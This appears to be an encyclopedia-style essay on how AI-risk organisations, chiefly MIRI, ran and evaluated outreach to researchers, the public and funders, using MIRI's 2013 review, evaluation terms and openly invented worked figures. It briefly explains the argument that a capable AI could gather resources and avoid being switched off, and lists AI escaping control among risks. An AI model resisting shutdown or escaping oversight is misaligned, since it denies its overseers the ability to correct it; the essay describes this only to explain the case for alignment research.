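# Outreach by AI-risk research organisations: reaching researchers, the public and funders, and judging the effects

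## What outreach is and what it is meant to change

Organisations that study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also try to change what other people think and do about those risks. This work is usually called outreach, and it includes giving talks, writing books, making videos, running workshops, briefing politicians and courting donors. Many of these organisations are research bodies, and outreach takes time and money away from research, so their staff have had to ask whether it was worth it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, published its own answer early. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) is a series of blog posts in which the executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, assessed the previous year's work, and the post of 20 January 2014 covers outreach.

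Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky later decided that this was wrong, because a machine can be extremely good at reaching its goals even if those goals take no account of human beings. According to MIRI's 2024 mission and strategy update, the organisation switched in about 2003 to the problem that researchers now call alignment, which is how to get an AI system more capable than its makers to pursue what they would want it to. MIRI believes that nobody is near a solution and that building such systems without one would very likely end in human extinction.

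Others in the field are less pessimistic about the odds and worry about a wider range of risks. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly chapter by Campos and Schiff on the field's donors and organisations, lists attacks on physical and financial infrastructure, manipulation of people, biological weapons and cyber warfare alongside AI systems that escape control. It adds that critics sometimes consider the gravest of these risks speculative.

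Publishing research does little about such a danger if nobody uses the research. When MIRI started, there was no field to hire from, with no university programmes and no credentials to identify good candidates. Private companies do most AI development, so a safety method matters only if people in those companies know about it and want to use it. The research may also arrive too late. MIRI came to expect this, and since 2023 its main aim has been an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

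### Three audiences

Outreach to researchers means papers, workshops, interviews and conversations meant to interest particular people in the problem. Its theory of change (the stated steps from an activity to its intended result) is that a capable person hears about the problem and starts to work on it, and the extra work makes a solution more likely to exist by the time anyone needs one. In 2013, MIRI ran workshops and wrote problem descriptions to find people to hire, acquaint more researchers with its agenda, and make progress on the problems themselves. A workshop that produces a theorem is both outreach and research, and Muehlhauser classed outreach to researchers as research in *2013 in Review*.

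General outreach addresses a broad audience rather than named individuals, and organisations have used it for two different purposes. One is to find the few people who will join, donate or start a research career. A talk that recruits one listener in ten serves this purpose even if it irritates the other nine. The other purpose is to make many voters worry about AI, because worried voters can make lawmakers act, and for this the same talk would be a failure. MIRI's early general outreach was largely a search for helpers. By May 2024, when MIRI set out its communications strategy, its main audience was lawmakers, and it aimed to reach them through the public because elected officials want to please their constituents.

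Not everyone at MIRI favoured working through the public. In a comment on the 2024 strategy update, Lisa Thiergart argued that the field had a greater shortage of technical arguments, ideally with empirical support, for government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers in AI companies. She expected influencing those companies and building a consensus among researchers to achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

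Funders matter because their money pays for the researchers and for outreach to everybody else. There are also few of them. Campos and Schiff report that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, had made $330 million in grants to the field by 2023. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and major support in 2020 and 2021, together with a smaller research programme, let it go without a formal fundraiser for about five years. For a budget of that size, one conversation with a foundation can raise more than years of appeals to the public. MIRI did not always plan for funders separately from other audiences. Its strategic plan of August 2011 listed "Outreach / education / fundraising" as a single priority, and according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter*, it carried out the outreach and education part mostly through a yearly conference and a new training centre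 for reasoning skills.

The audiences overlap in practice too. Muehlhauser expected MIRI to help promote *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and classed this as outreach to researchers because the book was a scholarly monograph. Campos and Schiff observe that the book went on to make the risks of AI a good deal better known.

### Who did the outreach, and when

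MIRI was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until early 2013. For its first four years it consisted only of Yudkowsky, doing research. By 2006 most of its effort went into outreach, chiefly the yearly Singularity Summit conference and the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of writings for people who want to reason better. In its 2024 update, MIRI says it spent about 2006 to 2012 building communities and fields of inquiry around reducing existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and solving problems well in general. Muehlhauser's review, written ten years closer to the events, supports these dates for the outreach period.

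In 2013 MIRI turned to research, partly because two more prestigious university centres were taking up public outreach. One was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom founded in 2005 by most accounts, though Campos and Schiff give 2003. The other was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. MIRI (2013) cited that centre's press coverage in November 2012 as an example of what an elite university's name could do. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the MIT professor Max Tegmark co-founded, also took up outreach in the middle of the decade and received a $10 million gift from Elon Musk in 2015. MIRI continued with research. It began a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017, and in December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that the programme had "largely failed".

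OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought the general public back into the discussion of AI risk. Campos and Schiff identify three events in 2023 that kept the subject in the news for months. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known scientists in the field, resigned from Google and cited his growing concern about the risks. The non-profit Center for AI Safety then published a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of the leading AI companies, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Part of the field took up public activism, with a pause as a core demand, and campaign groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI formed during this period.

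MIRI changed course in the same year. It announced in early 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on, though it left protests and grass-roots campaigning to others. MIRI's phases differ more in audience than in whether it did outreach. During its research years it reached out to people who might do technical work, and after 2023 it added lawmakers and the people who influence them.

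### A talk to forty people

The vocabulary for judging such efforts comes from the evaluation of foreign aid. Its use has spread well beyond aid, according to the *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Islamic Development Bank (IsDB).

Suppose a speaker explains the risks of AI to 40 people. The talk is an output, something the organisation produces. An outcome is a change in what people believe or do after the output reaches them. The glossary in the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* adds that outcomes are usually changes in behaviour or in organisations. If three of the 40 take up research on the problem within a year, that is an outcome, but attendance alone is not.

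The talk may not have caused this. Perhaps two of the three would have entered the field anyway. The counterfactual effect of the talk is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which here is 3 − 2 = 1 researcher. An evaluator can't observe how many would have entered without the talk and has to estimate it, most reliably with a control group. If 80 people want to come and the room holds 40, the organisers can draw lots for the places and compare the two groups a year later. With groups this small, though, a difference of one researcher could easily be due to chance.

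Campos and Schiff extend this reasoning to a grant for a researcher they call Alice. The grant's effect is how much further her line of research gets with her work than it would have without it. The money might have gone to Bob instead, and if ten other teams are after the same result, one might have found it anyway. Similarly, the speaker at the talk could have spent the day on something else.

Attribution means deciding how much of an outcome to credit to one cause among several. Under OECD/IsDB's definition, that cause need not be the only one, and in outreach it hardly ever is. Suppose the one extra researcher had also read a book about AI, and needed both the talk and the book to join the field. The talk then has a counterfactual effect of one researcher, and so does the book. The speaker and the publisher can each truthfully report a recruit, but adding their reports gives two where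 the field gained one. If either the talk or the book would have been enough, removing just one changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero, even though she would not have joined without at least one of them. Evaluators who cannot separate the causes often claim only contribution, meaning that a programme played some part together with others.

In 2013, MIRI gave one talk at Stanford University and another at Quixey, a technology company, each to about 40 people, as Muehlhauser remembered it. He knew that talks at the Effective Altruism Summit, a meeting of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, had led to some donations. MIRI had no specific evidence that the Stanford and Quixey talks had any result beyond contact with people who already supported it.

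### The result that nobody can observe

Outreach is meant to lower the chance of catastrophe, and gaining new researchers and donors is a means to that end. Nobody can observe that chance directly. A catastrophe would happen only once, and after an extinction nobody would be left to learn from it. If no catastrophe happens, the outreach may have helped, someone else's work may have helped, or the danger may have been small all along.

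Humanity's survival alone would be very weak evidence that outreach had worked, as some invented figures show. Suppose successful outreach would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 9 per cent, an enormous achievement for any organisation. Humanity then survives with probability 0.91 if the outreach worked and 0.90 if it did nothing. Seeing that humanity survived should therefore multiply an observer's odds that the outreach worked by 0.91/0.90, or about 1.01. Someone who began 50 per cent confident that it worked would end at 50.3 per cent. Environmental groups can judge their effects much more easily, as Campos and Schiff point out, because they can measure wildlife diversity, water quality and carbon dioxide emissions.

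Assessments of AI-risk outreach rely on intermediate signs such as viewers, recruits, donations, papers, signatures and laws. Viewers are easy to count, but an assessment based on viewing figures has to assume nearly every later step in the theory of change. A law that restricts dangerous AI development would be much closer to the goal, but so many people push for and against any law that it is very hard to tell how much outreach contributed.

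Assessors also need a view about AI itself to tell a good sign from a bad one. For example, one of the 40 listeners might take a job on the safety team at OpenAI or Anthropic. Campos and Schiff describe a long dispute in the field over such companies. Some people think these companies are far more concerned about the risks than their competitors are, and would count the new job as a success of the talk. Others hold them chiefly responsible for speeding up AI and doubt that their safety research makes up for it, so they could well count the job as a loss.

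## Choosing between a general audience and a selected one

An organisation with a fixed budget can hire a large hall and fill it with whoever will come, or it can look for small groups of people who seem likely to respond. In both cases the net value of the effort is roughly a product less a cost:

net value = (people reached × share who act × value of the act × share who would not have acted anyway) − cost

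Acting here means something like donating or starting a research career. The value of an action is the most the organisation would pay to have one more person take it. The last share limits the total to the value of actions that people would not have taken without the outreach.

Some invented numbers show how the choice works. Suppose an organisation is comparing one conference for 1,000 people with one talk to 30.

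| | Conference | Talk |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000 | 30 |
| Share who act | 1% | 10% |
| Value of the act | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Share who would not have acted anyway | 50% | 40% |
| Cost | $40,000 | $2,000 |
| Net value | $10,000 | $10,000 |

A larger share of listeners act after a talk to a selected audience than after one to a general audience, because the organiser chose them. But a selected audience also contains more people who were already likely to act, so a smaller share of those who act can be attributed to the talk.

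The organisation can count the people it reached and add up most of the cost, but it has to guess the rest, and the answer depends on those guesses. If 2 per cent of the conference audience act rather than 1 per cent, the conference is worth a net $60,000, but if only 0.5 per cent act, it loses $15,000. In an audience of 1,000, that is the difference between 20 people acting and 5, perhaps a year later, and an organiser who doesn't follow up will never notice it. The average value of an act is just as hard to estimate, since one listener who becomes a full-time researcher may matter more than a hundred who each give $50.

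The two options have equal net value in the table, but the talk costs a twentieth as much. With $40,000 the organisation could give 20 such talks and gain $200,000. But it would need 19 more audiences as good as the first, and selected audiences run out much sooner than the general public. The case for a mass event is therefore stronger once an organisation has spoken to most of the promising people it can find.

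The formula suits a search for helpers better than a political campaign because, in the formula, each act adds value on its own. In a campaign, several million worried voters may change a law even though one alone changes almost nothing.

### Why MIRI cut its public outreach

MIRI had to make this choice when Singularity University, a private teaching organisation in California, offered to buy the Singularity Summit. MIRI entered negotiations in mid-2012 and provisionally decided to do less outreach if the sale went through. Otherwise, it would have kept running the conference. The sale went through that December. In early 2013, MIRI's staff spent dozens of hours on planning and took advice from more than 20 outsiders. In April, they announced that they would put much less effort into public outreach.

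MIRI credited its earlier outreach, and the Summit in particular, with bringing its mission to thousands of people and substantially enlarging its network, but it doubted the marginal value of doing more. Conferences can be valuable on average even when the next one is hardly worth holding, for instance because most of the people likely to respond have already attended.

MIRI's other reason was the prestige of the university centres at Oxford and Cambridge. Prestige probably raises the share of listeners who act. If the centres will reach many of the same people anyway, a smaller share would act only because of MIRI. Both reasons are sensible, but they were judgements, and MIRI did not publish an estimate of what another year of public outreach would bring in.

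The organisation continued to serve people who had sought it out. Thousands of visitors read the short explanations of its mission on its website, and each month staff sent papers to dozens of personal contacts who had expressed an interest.

### What direct outreach produced in 2013

In his review of the year for MIRI, Muehlhauser divides general outreach into two kinds. Direct outreach presents the risk from advanced AI itself, which he calls the superintelligence control problem. Indirect outreach teaches ideas that make this problem easier to understand later, such as effective altruism, careful reasoning, global catastrophic risks and the "security mindset" (the habit of asking how a system could fail or be attacked).

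With no Summit in 2013, MIRI did little direct outreach, and its largest audience was online. The new website averaged 28,613 unique visitors a month from its launch in March, compared with 14,843 for the old one between July 2012 and February 2013. Three smaller sites together had about 2,500 visitors a month, nearly all at one site. The newsletter grew from 9,152 subscribers to 10,024. MIRI's Facebook page had about 5,000 likes, but Muehlhauser thought this number was artificially high because likes had twice arrived in unusual bursts that nobody could explain. Counts of people reached can therefore be wrong, even though reach seems the easiest term in the formula to count.

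Talks reached far fewer people. Besides the talks to about 40 people each at Stanford and Quixey, Muehlhauser remembered audiences of about 30 at Oxford, 20 at Facebook, 15 at the software company Heroku and 50 at the Effective Altruism Summit. MIRI also held two events in the San Francisco Bay Area, one to relaunch itself under its new name and one for *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat's book on the dangers of AI. About 65 people came to the first and 75 to the second, most of them close friends of MIRI. MIRI had invited several major journalists to each event, but no major press story followed.

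Readers bought 1,379 copies of the ebook *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* between April and November. Another ebook, a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, had at least 1,240 downloads from September onwards. Muehlhauser's online review of Barrat's book provides rare evidence of what share of readers act. It had about 8,500 page views in its first month and led to at least 20 purchases, or roughly one for every 425 views. A colleague's review on another site led to at least 60 purchases. Buying a book, however, is a much smaller step than donating to a research institute or joining one.

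Muehlhauser thought the new website was clearly worthwhile and guessed that the ebooks, which had cost little to make, were too. He valued social media and the two events for keeping existing supporters in touch. He rated networking events lowest, because MIRI's staff had tried several ways of presenting AI risk to new people there and, as far as he could tell, the result was "negligible value".

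The talks allow the nearest thing to a comparison. Only the one at the Effective Altruism Summit, with about 50 listeners, brought donations that MIRI could trace. The other five, with about 145 listeners in total, brought no new help that MIRI knew of. Muehlhauser had not expected results so soon, but he counted their absence as some evidence against those talks. The difference in audience is a plausible cause. But people at an effective altruism meeting have often come to find out where to give, so they may have been about to donate anyway, perhaps to MIRI. A donation soon after a talk is also easier to notice than a Stanford student taking up research three years later.

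### What indirect outreach produced

MIRI's most unusual outreach was a novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction about rational thinking that Yudkowsky published online chapter by chapter as he wrote it. It was his private project, but MIRI kept paying his salary while he took time off from other work to write it. In 2013 MIRI gave more than 2,500 paperback copies of the first 17 chapters to schools, universities and companies.

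The paperback stops in the middle of chapter 17, so readers who want to continue have to go to that chapter on the website. Chapter 17 got significantly more visits than any other chapter except the first ten and the newest. Muehlhauser's best guess from this was that the paperback brought 100 to 400 people a month to the site.

The upper figure looks optimistic. If each copy sent one reader to the site, 400 readers a month would account for all 2,500 copies in about six months, so nearly everyone who received a copy would have to read 17 chapters and want more, unless people passed their copies on. The lower figure would take about two years, which is easier to believe. Both figures count people who wanted to keep reading a story. There is stronger evidence for the novel's value to MIRI in the answers Muehlhauser got when he regularly asked new donors and researchers how they had first come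 across MIRI's ideas. They named the novel most often, followed by the Sequences.

MIRI also published six substantial posts on Less Wrong, a web forum on reasoning that Yudkowsky had founded, covering subjects such as decision theory and rough numerical estimation. Muehlhauser found the posts' effects hard to measure. Carl Shulman, a MIRI researcher, did research and career counselling for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Muehlhauser reported that this work had measurably increased the money and attention going to long-term causes, including AI risk, but he gave no figures.

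Muehlhauser concluded that indirect outreach had shown its value more clearly and quickly than direct outreach. MIRI was still collecting data on both, which he thought would probably adjust the conclusion slightly rather than overturn it. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) calls the novel "surprisingly effective" as outreach but gives no new figures. It is much shorter than the five-part review of 2013, which Muehlhauser had decided took more effort than it was worth.

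### Inferential distance and the audience filter

Muehlhauser attributed the failures to inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already believes and the claim being made. The case for worrying about advanced AI has many such steps. A listener has to accept that machines could become much more intelligent than people. They must also accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, including one that humans would find worthless. Next is the idea of convergent instrumental values, that a machine with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Finally, the listener must believe that the machine's makers might fail to correct it, and that work done today could help.

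If a newcomer has a 70 per cent chance of accepting each of these five steps, given that they accepted the ones before, their chance of accepting all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. Someone who already accepts three of them has only two left, so their chance is 0.7², or 49 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why the same talk might persuade one audience but not another.

Muehlhauser also relied on the audience filter, the trait a channel selects for in its audience. In MIRI's early years, Yudkowsky argued directly for research on superintelligence, which attracted people interested in future technology. Some of them were helpful, but Muehlhauser says the typical reply to Yudkowsky's basic arguments about machine goals resembled free association. Yudkowsky then wrote the Sequences and the novel, which attract people who want to improve their own reasoning. In MIRI's experience,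 these people were more likely to do something useful when they later heard the case about AI.

The two explanations are compatible, but they lead to different plans. If inferential distance is the obstacle, the novel works by teaching, and it should help almost anyone who can be persuaded to read it. If the novel works as a filter, it merely finds people who already reason well, and an organisation could skip it and make its case directly wherever such people gather, such as at mathematics competitions. MIRI could have tested which explanation was right by offering paperbacks to a random half of the students at several schools and later giving all the students the same talk about AI. If the half offered the novel responded better, reading it must have helped, since chance alone decided who was offered a copy.

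Without such an experiment, other explanations remain possible. One is length of exposure, since anyone who finishes 17 chapters has spent hours with Yudkowsky's way of thinking, while an audience at Heroku heard a single talk. Another is that the novel already had a large following in 2012, so the donors and researchers who named it in 2013 were partly the result of earlier years' writing. The new website and ebooks had only had a few months to attract donors and researchers.

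The novel's entertainment value may also matter, because a funny story can reach so many people that it leads the list of first contacts even if a smaller share of its readers ever act. Muehlhauser's tally counts helpers but not the far larger number of readers who did nothing, so it can't be used to compare the share of readers who act with the share of a talk's audience who do.

Finally, the novel's author worked at MIRI, and his readers often moved on to Less Wrong, where people regularly discussed AI risk. In a 2012 survey of the forum's readers, 22 per cent of the 1,195 respondents had come to it through the novel. Other members could then make the direct case to them repeatedly. An equally good novel about reasoning by someone with no connection to AI research might not have led anyone to MIRI.

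The same survey of the forum's readers suggests that few people, even in a well-filtered audience, go on to help. Respondents reported giving an average of $309 a year to MIRI and its sister organisation for rationality training, but at least three quarters of those who answered the question gave nothing. A few large donors can still make such an audience worth having. Asked which catastrophe was most likely to kill more than 90 per cent of humanity by 2100, 13.5 per cent chose hostile AI, MIRI's central concern, fewer than chose an engineered pandemic or environmental collapse.

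### Perhaps the message was the problem

All these explanations assume that MIRI had the right message and needed the right audience for it. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, doubted this in a conversation with Muehlhauser, which MIRI (2014) summarised. He thought that cultural distance and poor communication were perhaps bigger obstacles than inferential distance when MIRI approached researchers. He would have started with the harm that badly engineered systems do, an argument that listeners can accept without any view about superintelligence. Such systems were becoming more independent and more widely used, so researchers needed to find ways to avoid unacceptable errors.

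Muehlhauser replied that the researchers he met had never thought about the subject, rather than having considered his arguments and rejected them. One would say that human-level AI was 300 years away, then admit when questioned that this was a guess. Muehlhauser attributed this to inferential distance. Steinhardt thought the researchers' attitude was reasonable, because people have a terrible record of predicting technology far ahead and a scientist can work on the next problem without knowing when human-level AI will arrive. Steinhardt considered AI safety very important, but he had disagreed with some of the first claims he saw on MIRI's website, including the orthogonality thesis. Long preparation wouldn't necessarily have changed his mind, and he could be useful without changing it.

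Muehlhauser accepted that Steinhardt's framing would persuade more researchers, and he had once drafted a similar document. Some people around MIRI objected that it would lead researchers to work on things of hardly any value. Muehlhauser had learned from the workshops that people who treated MIRI's problems as pure mathematics could work all day without producing anything useful for AI safety. In the formula, a message that is easier to accept raises the share of people who act but may lower the value of what they do. A society of specialists might still prefer such a message, but MIRI wanted particular research done.

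Steinhardt also thought that much of Yudkowsky's writing was neither clear nor concise, though it was good at persuading people of a particular view. Muehlhauser agreed that Yudkowsky aimed more to excite readers than to be clear. The writing had attracted many people to Less Wrong, but Steinhardt doubted that it suited the sceptical researchers whom MIRI most wanted. A style that selects well for donors can be a poor way to find scientists.

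In October 2013, Steinhardt and Muehlhauser debated MIRI's strategy with Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later co-founded Anthropic. According to the summary in MIRI (2014), Karnofsky and Amodei thought it relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety issues and do something useful, while Yudkowsky thought it hard. In the transcript from MIRI (2014), Yudkowsky ranked dangers from easiest to hardest for people to understand: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI. He believed that governments could understand the dangers up to about engineered viruses. He said that much of his strategy came from seeing Foresight, a nanotechnology organisation, try to engage academics and fail. Amodei replied that he thought Foresight was wrong about nanotechnology. If so, the academics may have understood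 Foresight's case and found it weak.

Events in the following months supported Karnofsky and Amodei's view, at least on attracting attention. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) credits the university centres and the Future of Life Institute with substantial success in public outreach, helped by their university connections and impressive advisers. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had also been raising the subject at AI conferences. MIRI had heard that, as a result, AI researchers were starting to ask what they and their students could do about the problem. This report was second-hand, and it doesn't show that the researchers went on to do anything. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a direct message must fail with people who haven't had years of preparation, because a respected messenger seems to have made up for much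 of the inferential distance.

### Choosing channels by what they preserve

Some effective altruists came to prefer selected audiences for a different reason. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, Vaughan (2017) argued that movement builders should prefer channels that preserve the nuance of their ideas, and reported that this reasoning had made the Centre for Effective Altruism sceptical of the mass media. According to the Centre's *Models of Community Building*, a channel is likely to have higher fidelity if it can carry more ideas, or more nuanced ones, and lets the audience respond. In-person conversations and detailed research articles do much better on this test than mass media. The document also recommends making people more favourable to the community's ideas, as well as more aware of them.

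Inferential distance, which concerns where listeners start, is a separate problem from fidelity, which concerns what they take away. A listener at a networking event may understand MIRI's claim exactly and still think it absurd because of inferential distance. A newspaper reader may readily accept a distorted version of the message and come away eager to stop killer robots, which is a failure of fidelity.

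Organisations have to weigh fidelity against the number of people reached, and sometimes reach matters more. *Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts the model and shares some of the scepticism about mass media, but argues that organisations should still have an official presence on social media. A short post may have little nuance but still lead a reader to something with more. MIRI's paperback worked similarly, stopping mid-chapter with the rest of the story online.

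### MIRI's policy after 2013

In early 2014 Muehlhauser expected to cut direct outreach further and do more indirect outreach, with more chapters and paperbacks of the novel and an ebook of the Sequences. By the middle of the year MIRI was planning to reduce its public outreach overall and leave most of it to the university centres, the Future of Life Institute, Russell and others such as Barrat. MIRI now listed the book of the Sequences under recruitment, because it had noticed that the people who contributed most to its research had read them. But long-time readers are also the most likely to contribute, so this doesn't show that the book would turn a new reader into a researcher.

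MIRI gave four talks at two effective altruism meetings in 2014, which fits the lesson it had drawn from the previous year's donations. It also hosted Bostrom at Berkeley on his book tour. Yudkowsky continued the novel, but the ebook of the Sequences slipped to March 2015. Public discussion of AI risk grew a great deal, mostly because of other people. MIRI credited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the public warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and the work of the newer organisations.

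This growth supports MIRI's belief that others could do public outreach without it. MIRI's own outreach might still have helped, since nobody knows what another Summit would have added. Bostrom and the other newcomers were also making the direct case to a wide audience, an approach MIRI had found very unproductive.

In a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum on 12 October 2016, MIRI staff were asked how the shift from outreach to research had worked out. MIRI's rough estimate was six hours of research for every hour of outreach, which would put outreach at about a seventh of the two combined. Total outreach was probably rising, although its share of MIRI's work was shrinking as the research team grew (MIRI, 2016).

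MIRI was spending more of its outreach time talking with AI groups and preparing research collaborations, and less on spreading ideas among intellectuals and futurists. Interest in AI risk had risen sharply in the previous two years, so academics were easier to engage, and people at OpenAI, Google, Berkeley and Oxford were now often better placed than MIRI to talk to sceptics and newcomers. MIRI was still leaving general audiences largely to others, though it would address the public again once it wanted legislation.

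### Ranking the audiences in 2026

Effective altruists often compare causes by scale (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (how readily extra effort brings progress). A tentative ranking from 2026 applies these criteria to three audiences for AI safety communication: the general public, policymakers, and the technical and executive staff of the leading AI companies. The ratings are explicitly based on judgement.

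Staff at AI companies have the most influence per person, since a few hundred people make the decisions that most shape the technology. But the companies already have safety teams and constantly hear from outside critics, and their staff mostly know the arguments. If commercial competition keeps them from acting, explaining the risk again will achieve little. Policymakers also have a lot of direct influence, and they respond to briefings and personal relationships when an organisation can get access to them. But many policy institutes and fellowships, as well as the industry, already try to influence them, so another organisation adds less.

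The public appears to be the most neglected audience and may also be the most underrated. It has a large influence, mainly through policymakers. Campaigns can change public attitudes, usually modestly. Political scientists disagree about whether such changes affect policy. Some find that economic elites dominate American policy, while others find that public opinion does matter, especially on issues voters care about.

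These tests correspond loosely to the formula for a single event. Scale combines the number of people with the value of their acts, tractability resembles the share who act, and neglectedness stands in for the share who would not have acted anyway. Because these factors are multiplied, the public is a poor audience if its opinions hardly affect policy, however neglected it is. Treating the public as one audience also hides the differences that mattered most to MIRI in 2013, when people at the Effective Altruism Summit and people at a networking event would all have counted as members of the public. An organisation that wants donors or researchers can look for a few suitable people within the public, but one that wants a law needs a great many voters or access to the people who write it. The 2026 ranking does not include an estimate of how many voters would be enough.

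## Reaching researchers

At the end of 2013, MIRI had five full-time employees, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher. Two good hires would triple its full-time research staff. A researcher also continues to have effects after the outreach ends, by publishing papers, teaching students and making the subject more respectable to colleagues. Suppose MIRI would have paid $200,000 to gain another capable researcher. A conversation with a 1 per cent chance of recruiting one is then worth $2,000, as much as an article that raises an average of 50 cents from each of 4,000 readers. The figures are invented, but they show why an organisation might sensibly spend days on one person.

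Researchers are hard to persuade for reasons besides inferential distance. They already have a research programme, and their funding and reputation depend on it. They know current AI systems well, so they notice when an argument about future systems relies on speculation. Even those who accept the whole argument still need a problem that suits their training and that journal or conference reviewers would take seriously, so outreach has to offer such problems as well as arguments.

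### Problems that a mathematician can work on

One of MIRI's methods was to try to state parts of the alignment problem precisely enough that mathematicians could work on them out of curiosity, without having to share MIRI's views about AI.

The clearest example is a machine that may replace itself with an improved version only if it can prove that the new version will act safely. The new version will also act on proofs, so the old one needs some assurance that whatever the new one proves is true. If both reason within the same formal system, T, then T has to prove, for every action, that "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe." Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules this out. Under the theorem, T can prove such a sentence only for actions it can already prove safe, so if T could prove it for every action, T would prove every action safe, including the dangerous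 ones. The machine could still trust a successor that used a weaker system, but then each generation would have to reason less powerfully than the one before.

A logician can find MIRI's "Löbian obstacle" interesting without having any opinion about AI. Another MIRI problem is how computer programs that can read each other's code might cooperate. Muehlhauser found earlier academic work related to every open problem Yudkowsky had described. He concluded that MIRI could present its research in ways that universities would accept, although the people who treated the problems as pure mathematics had contributed less.

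The paper on the Löbian obstacle took about two months of researchers' time to write, so MIRI tried a quicker method for the next problem. Yudkowsky put his rough thoughts into a Facebook group, and Robby Bensinger worked with several others to turn them into posts on Less Wrong. When Muehlhauser talked to the leading researchers he wanted as collaborators, perhaps their most common complaint was that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to follow without more effort than they were willing to make. The new method saved research time but may have made this problem worse, because a blog post is unlikely to satisfy someone who wants more formality.

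### The workshops

In November 2012, four researchers spent a week together at MIRI and produced a new result in probabilistic logic. This encouraged MIRI to hold five workshops in 2013. The first, in April, lasted three weeks and had 12 participants, though only five could stay for all of it. MIRI wanted to try many problems with many people to see which problems they could make progress on and who was likely to contribute in future. The other four workshops lasted a week each and had between 8 and 13 participants. Every workshop opened with a day or two of tutorials so that newcomers could start working on the problems.

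Altogether 35 researchers took part in MIRI's workshops, not counting seven visitors who came only for a first day. MIRI began taking applications in June and had 227 serious ones by the end of the year. It judged 60 of them promising and had 47 still to process. Of the promising applicants, 23 attended a workshop in 2013. About half of these, roughly a dozen people, had had little or no previous contact with MIRI. That is a modest number, but it is much better evidence of reach than a count of page views.

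Muehlhauser expected to hire two of the participants in the first half of 2014, one of them subject to a visa. These expected hires were the most valuable outcome, though MIRI might have found the two without the workshops if it already knew them. First-time participants gave a median of 8.5 out of 10 when asked how happy they were that they had come. But they had chosen to spend a week on mathematics, and MIRI had selected them, so a high score was likely whether or not their later work changed.

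The participants were also junior. Fifteen of the 35 had a doctorate, mostly in mathematics, but only three held a faculty post, and nearly all were under 30. Muehlhauser wanted more experienced people because they would know related results, have better research habits and be able to write papers that pass peer review. Professors can also give a problem to their students, which spreads the work without further effort from MIRI.

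He admitted that participants had done less independent work on MIRI's problems after being introduced to them than he had hoped. Their inexperience and MIRI's unclear writing probably contributed. The participants may also have had nowhere to do the work. Graduate students who enjoyed the workshop returned to supervisors who wanted them to work on other things, and in 2013 hardly any university would have hired someone to study the Löbian obstacle.

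Averages can be a poor way to describe this kind of outreach, as a smaller project shows. MIRI published a list of recommended courses for people who wanted to do its mathematics, and only about a dozen people contacted it about the page in 2013. One reader was Nate Soares, who later led MIRI. He used the textbooks on the list to improve his mathematics quickly enough to attend a workshop that year. If the list made the difference, its effect on him alone was enough to justify it, though he might have found suitable textbooks elsewhere.

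### Interviews, explanations and informed critics

MIRI also published interviews with experts and analyses written by its own people. MIRI gave rough figures for the staff time that each took.

| Format | Number in 2013 | Staff time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Expert interview | 16 | A few hours |
| Short analysis | 14 | 5–25 person-hours |
| Long analysis | 9 | 10–60 person-hours |

On these figures, the long analyses took between 90 and 540 hours in total. If each interview took four hours, all 16 took 64 hours. Interviews take MIRI little time partly because the expert supplies most of the content, and MIRI's figures leave out the expert's time.

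MIRI's interviews with the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Hadi Esmaeilzadeh each had about 13,500 page views, compared with about 15,500 for its most popular analysis of the year. Muehlhauser planned to publish at least four interviews a month in 2014. He valued them more for building relationships with useful experts than for their readership, but he had no measurements to support this judgement. An expert who enjoys an interview about computer chips may never think about superintelligence again, so the value of the relationship depends on what MIRI does with it afterwards.

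Muehlhauser also wanted to spend more time explaining existing ideas and less on new strategy research. MIRI and its collaborators at Oxford had a large backlog of finished ideas that nobody had explained clearly, and writing these up took less work than producing new ones. Graduate students were already asking for research topics, though experienced professors were not. Some supervisors had also told him how long it took to find good projects for their students, so MIRI planned to publish short descriptions of suitable ones. Nick Beckstead had already written a philosophy dissertation on shaping the far future, partly because of conversations with people at the Future of Humanity Institute.

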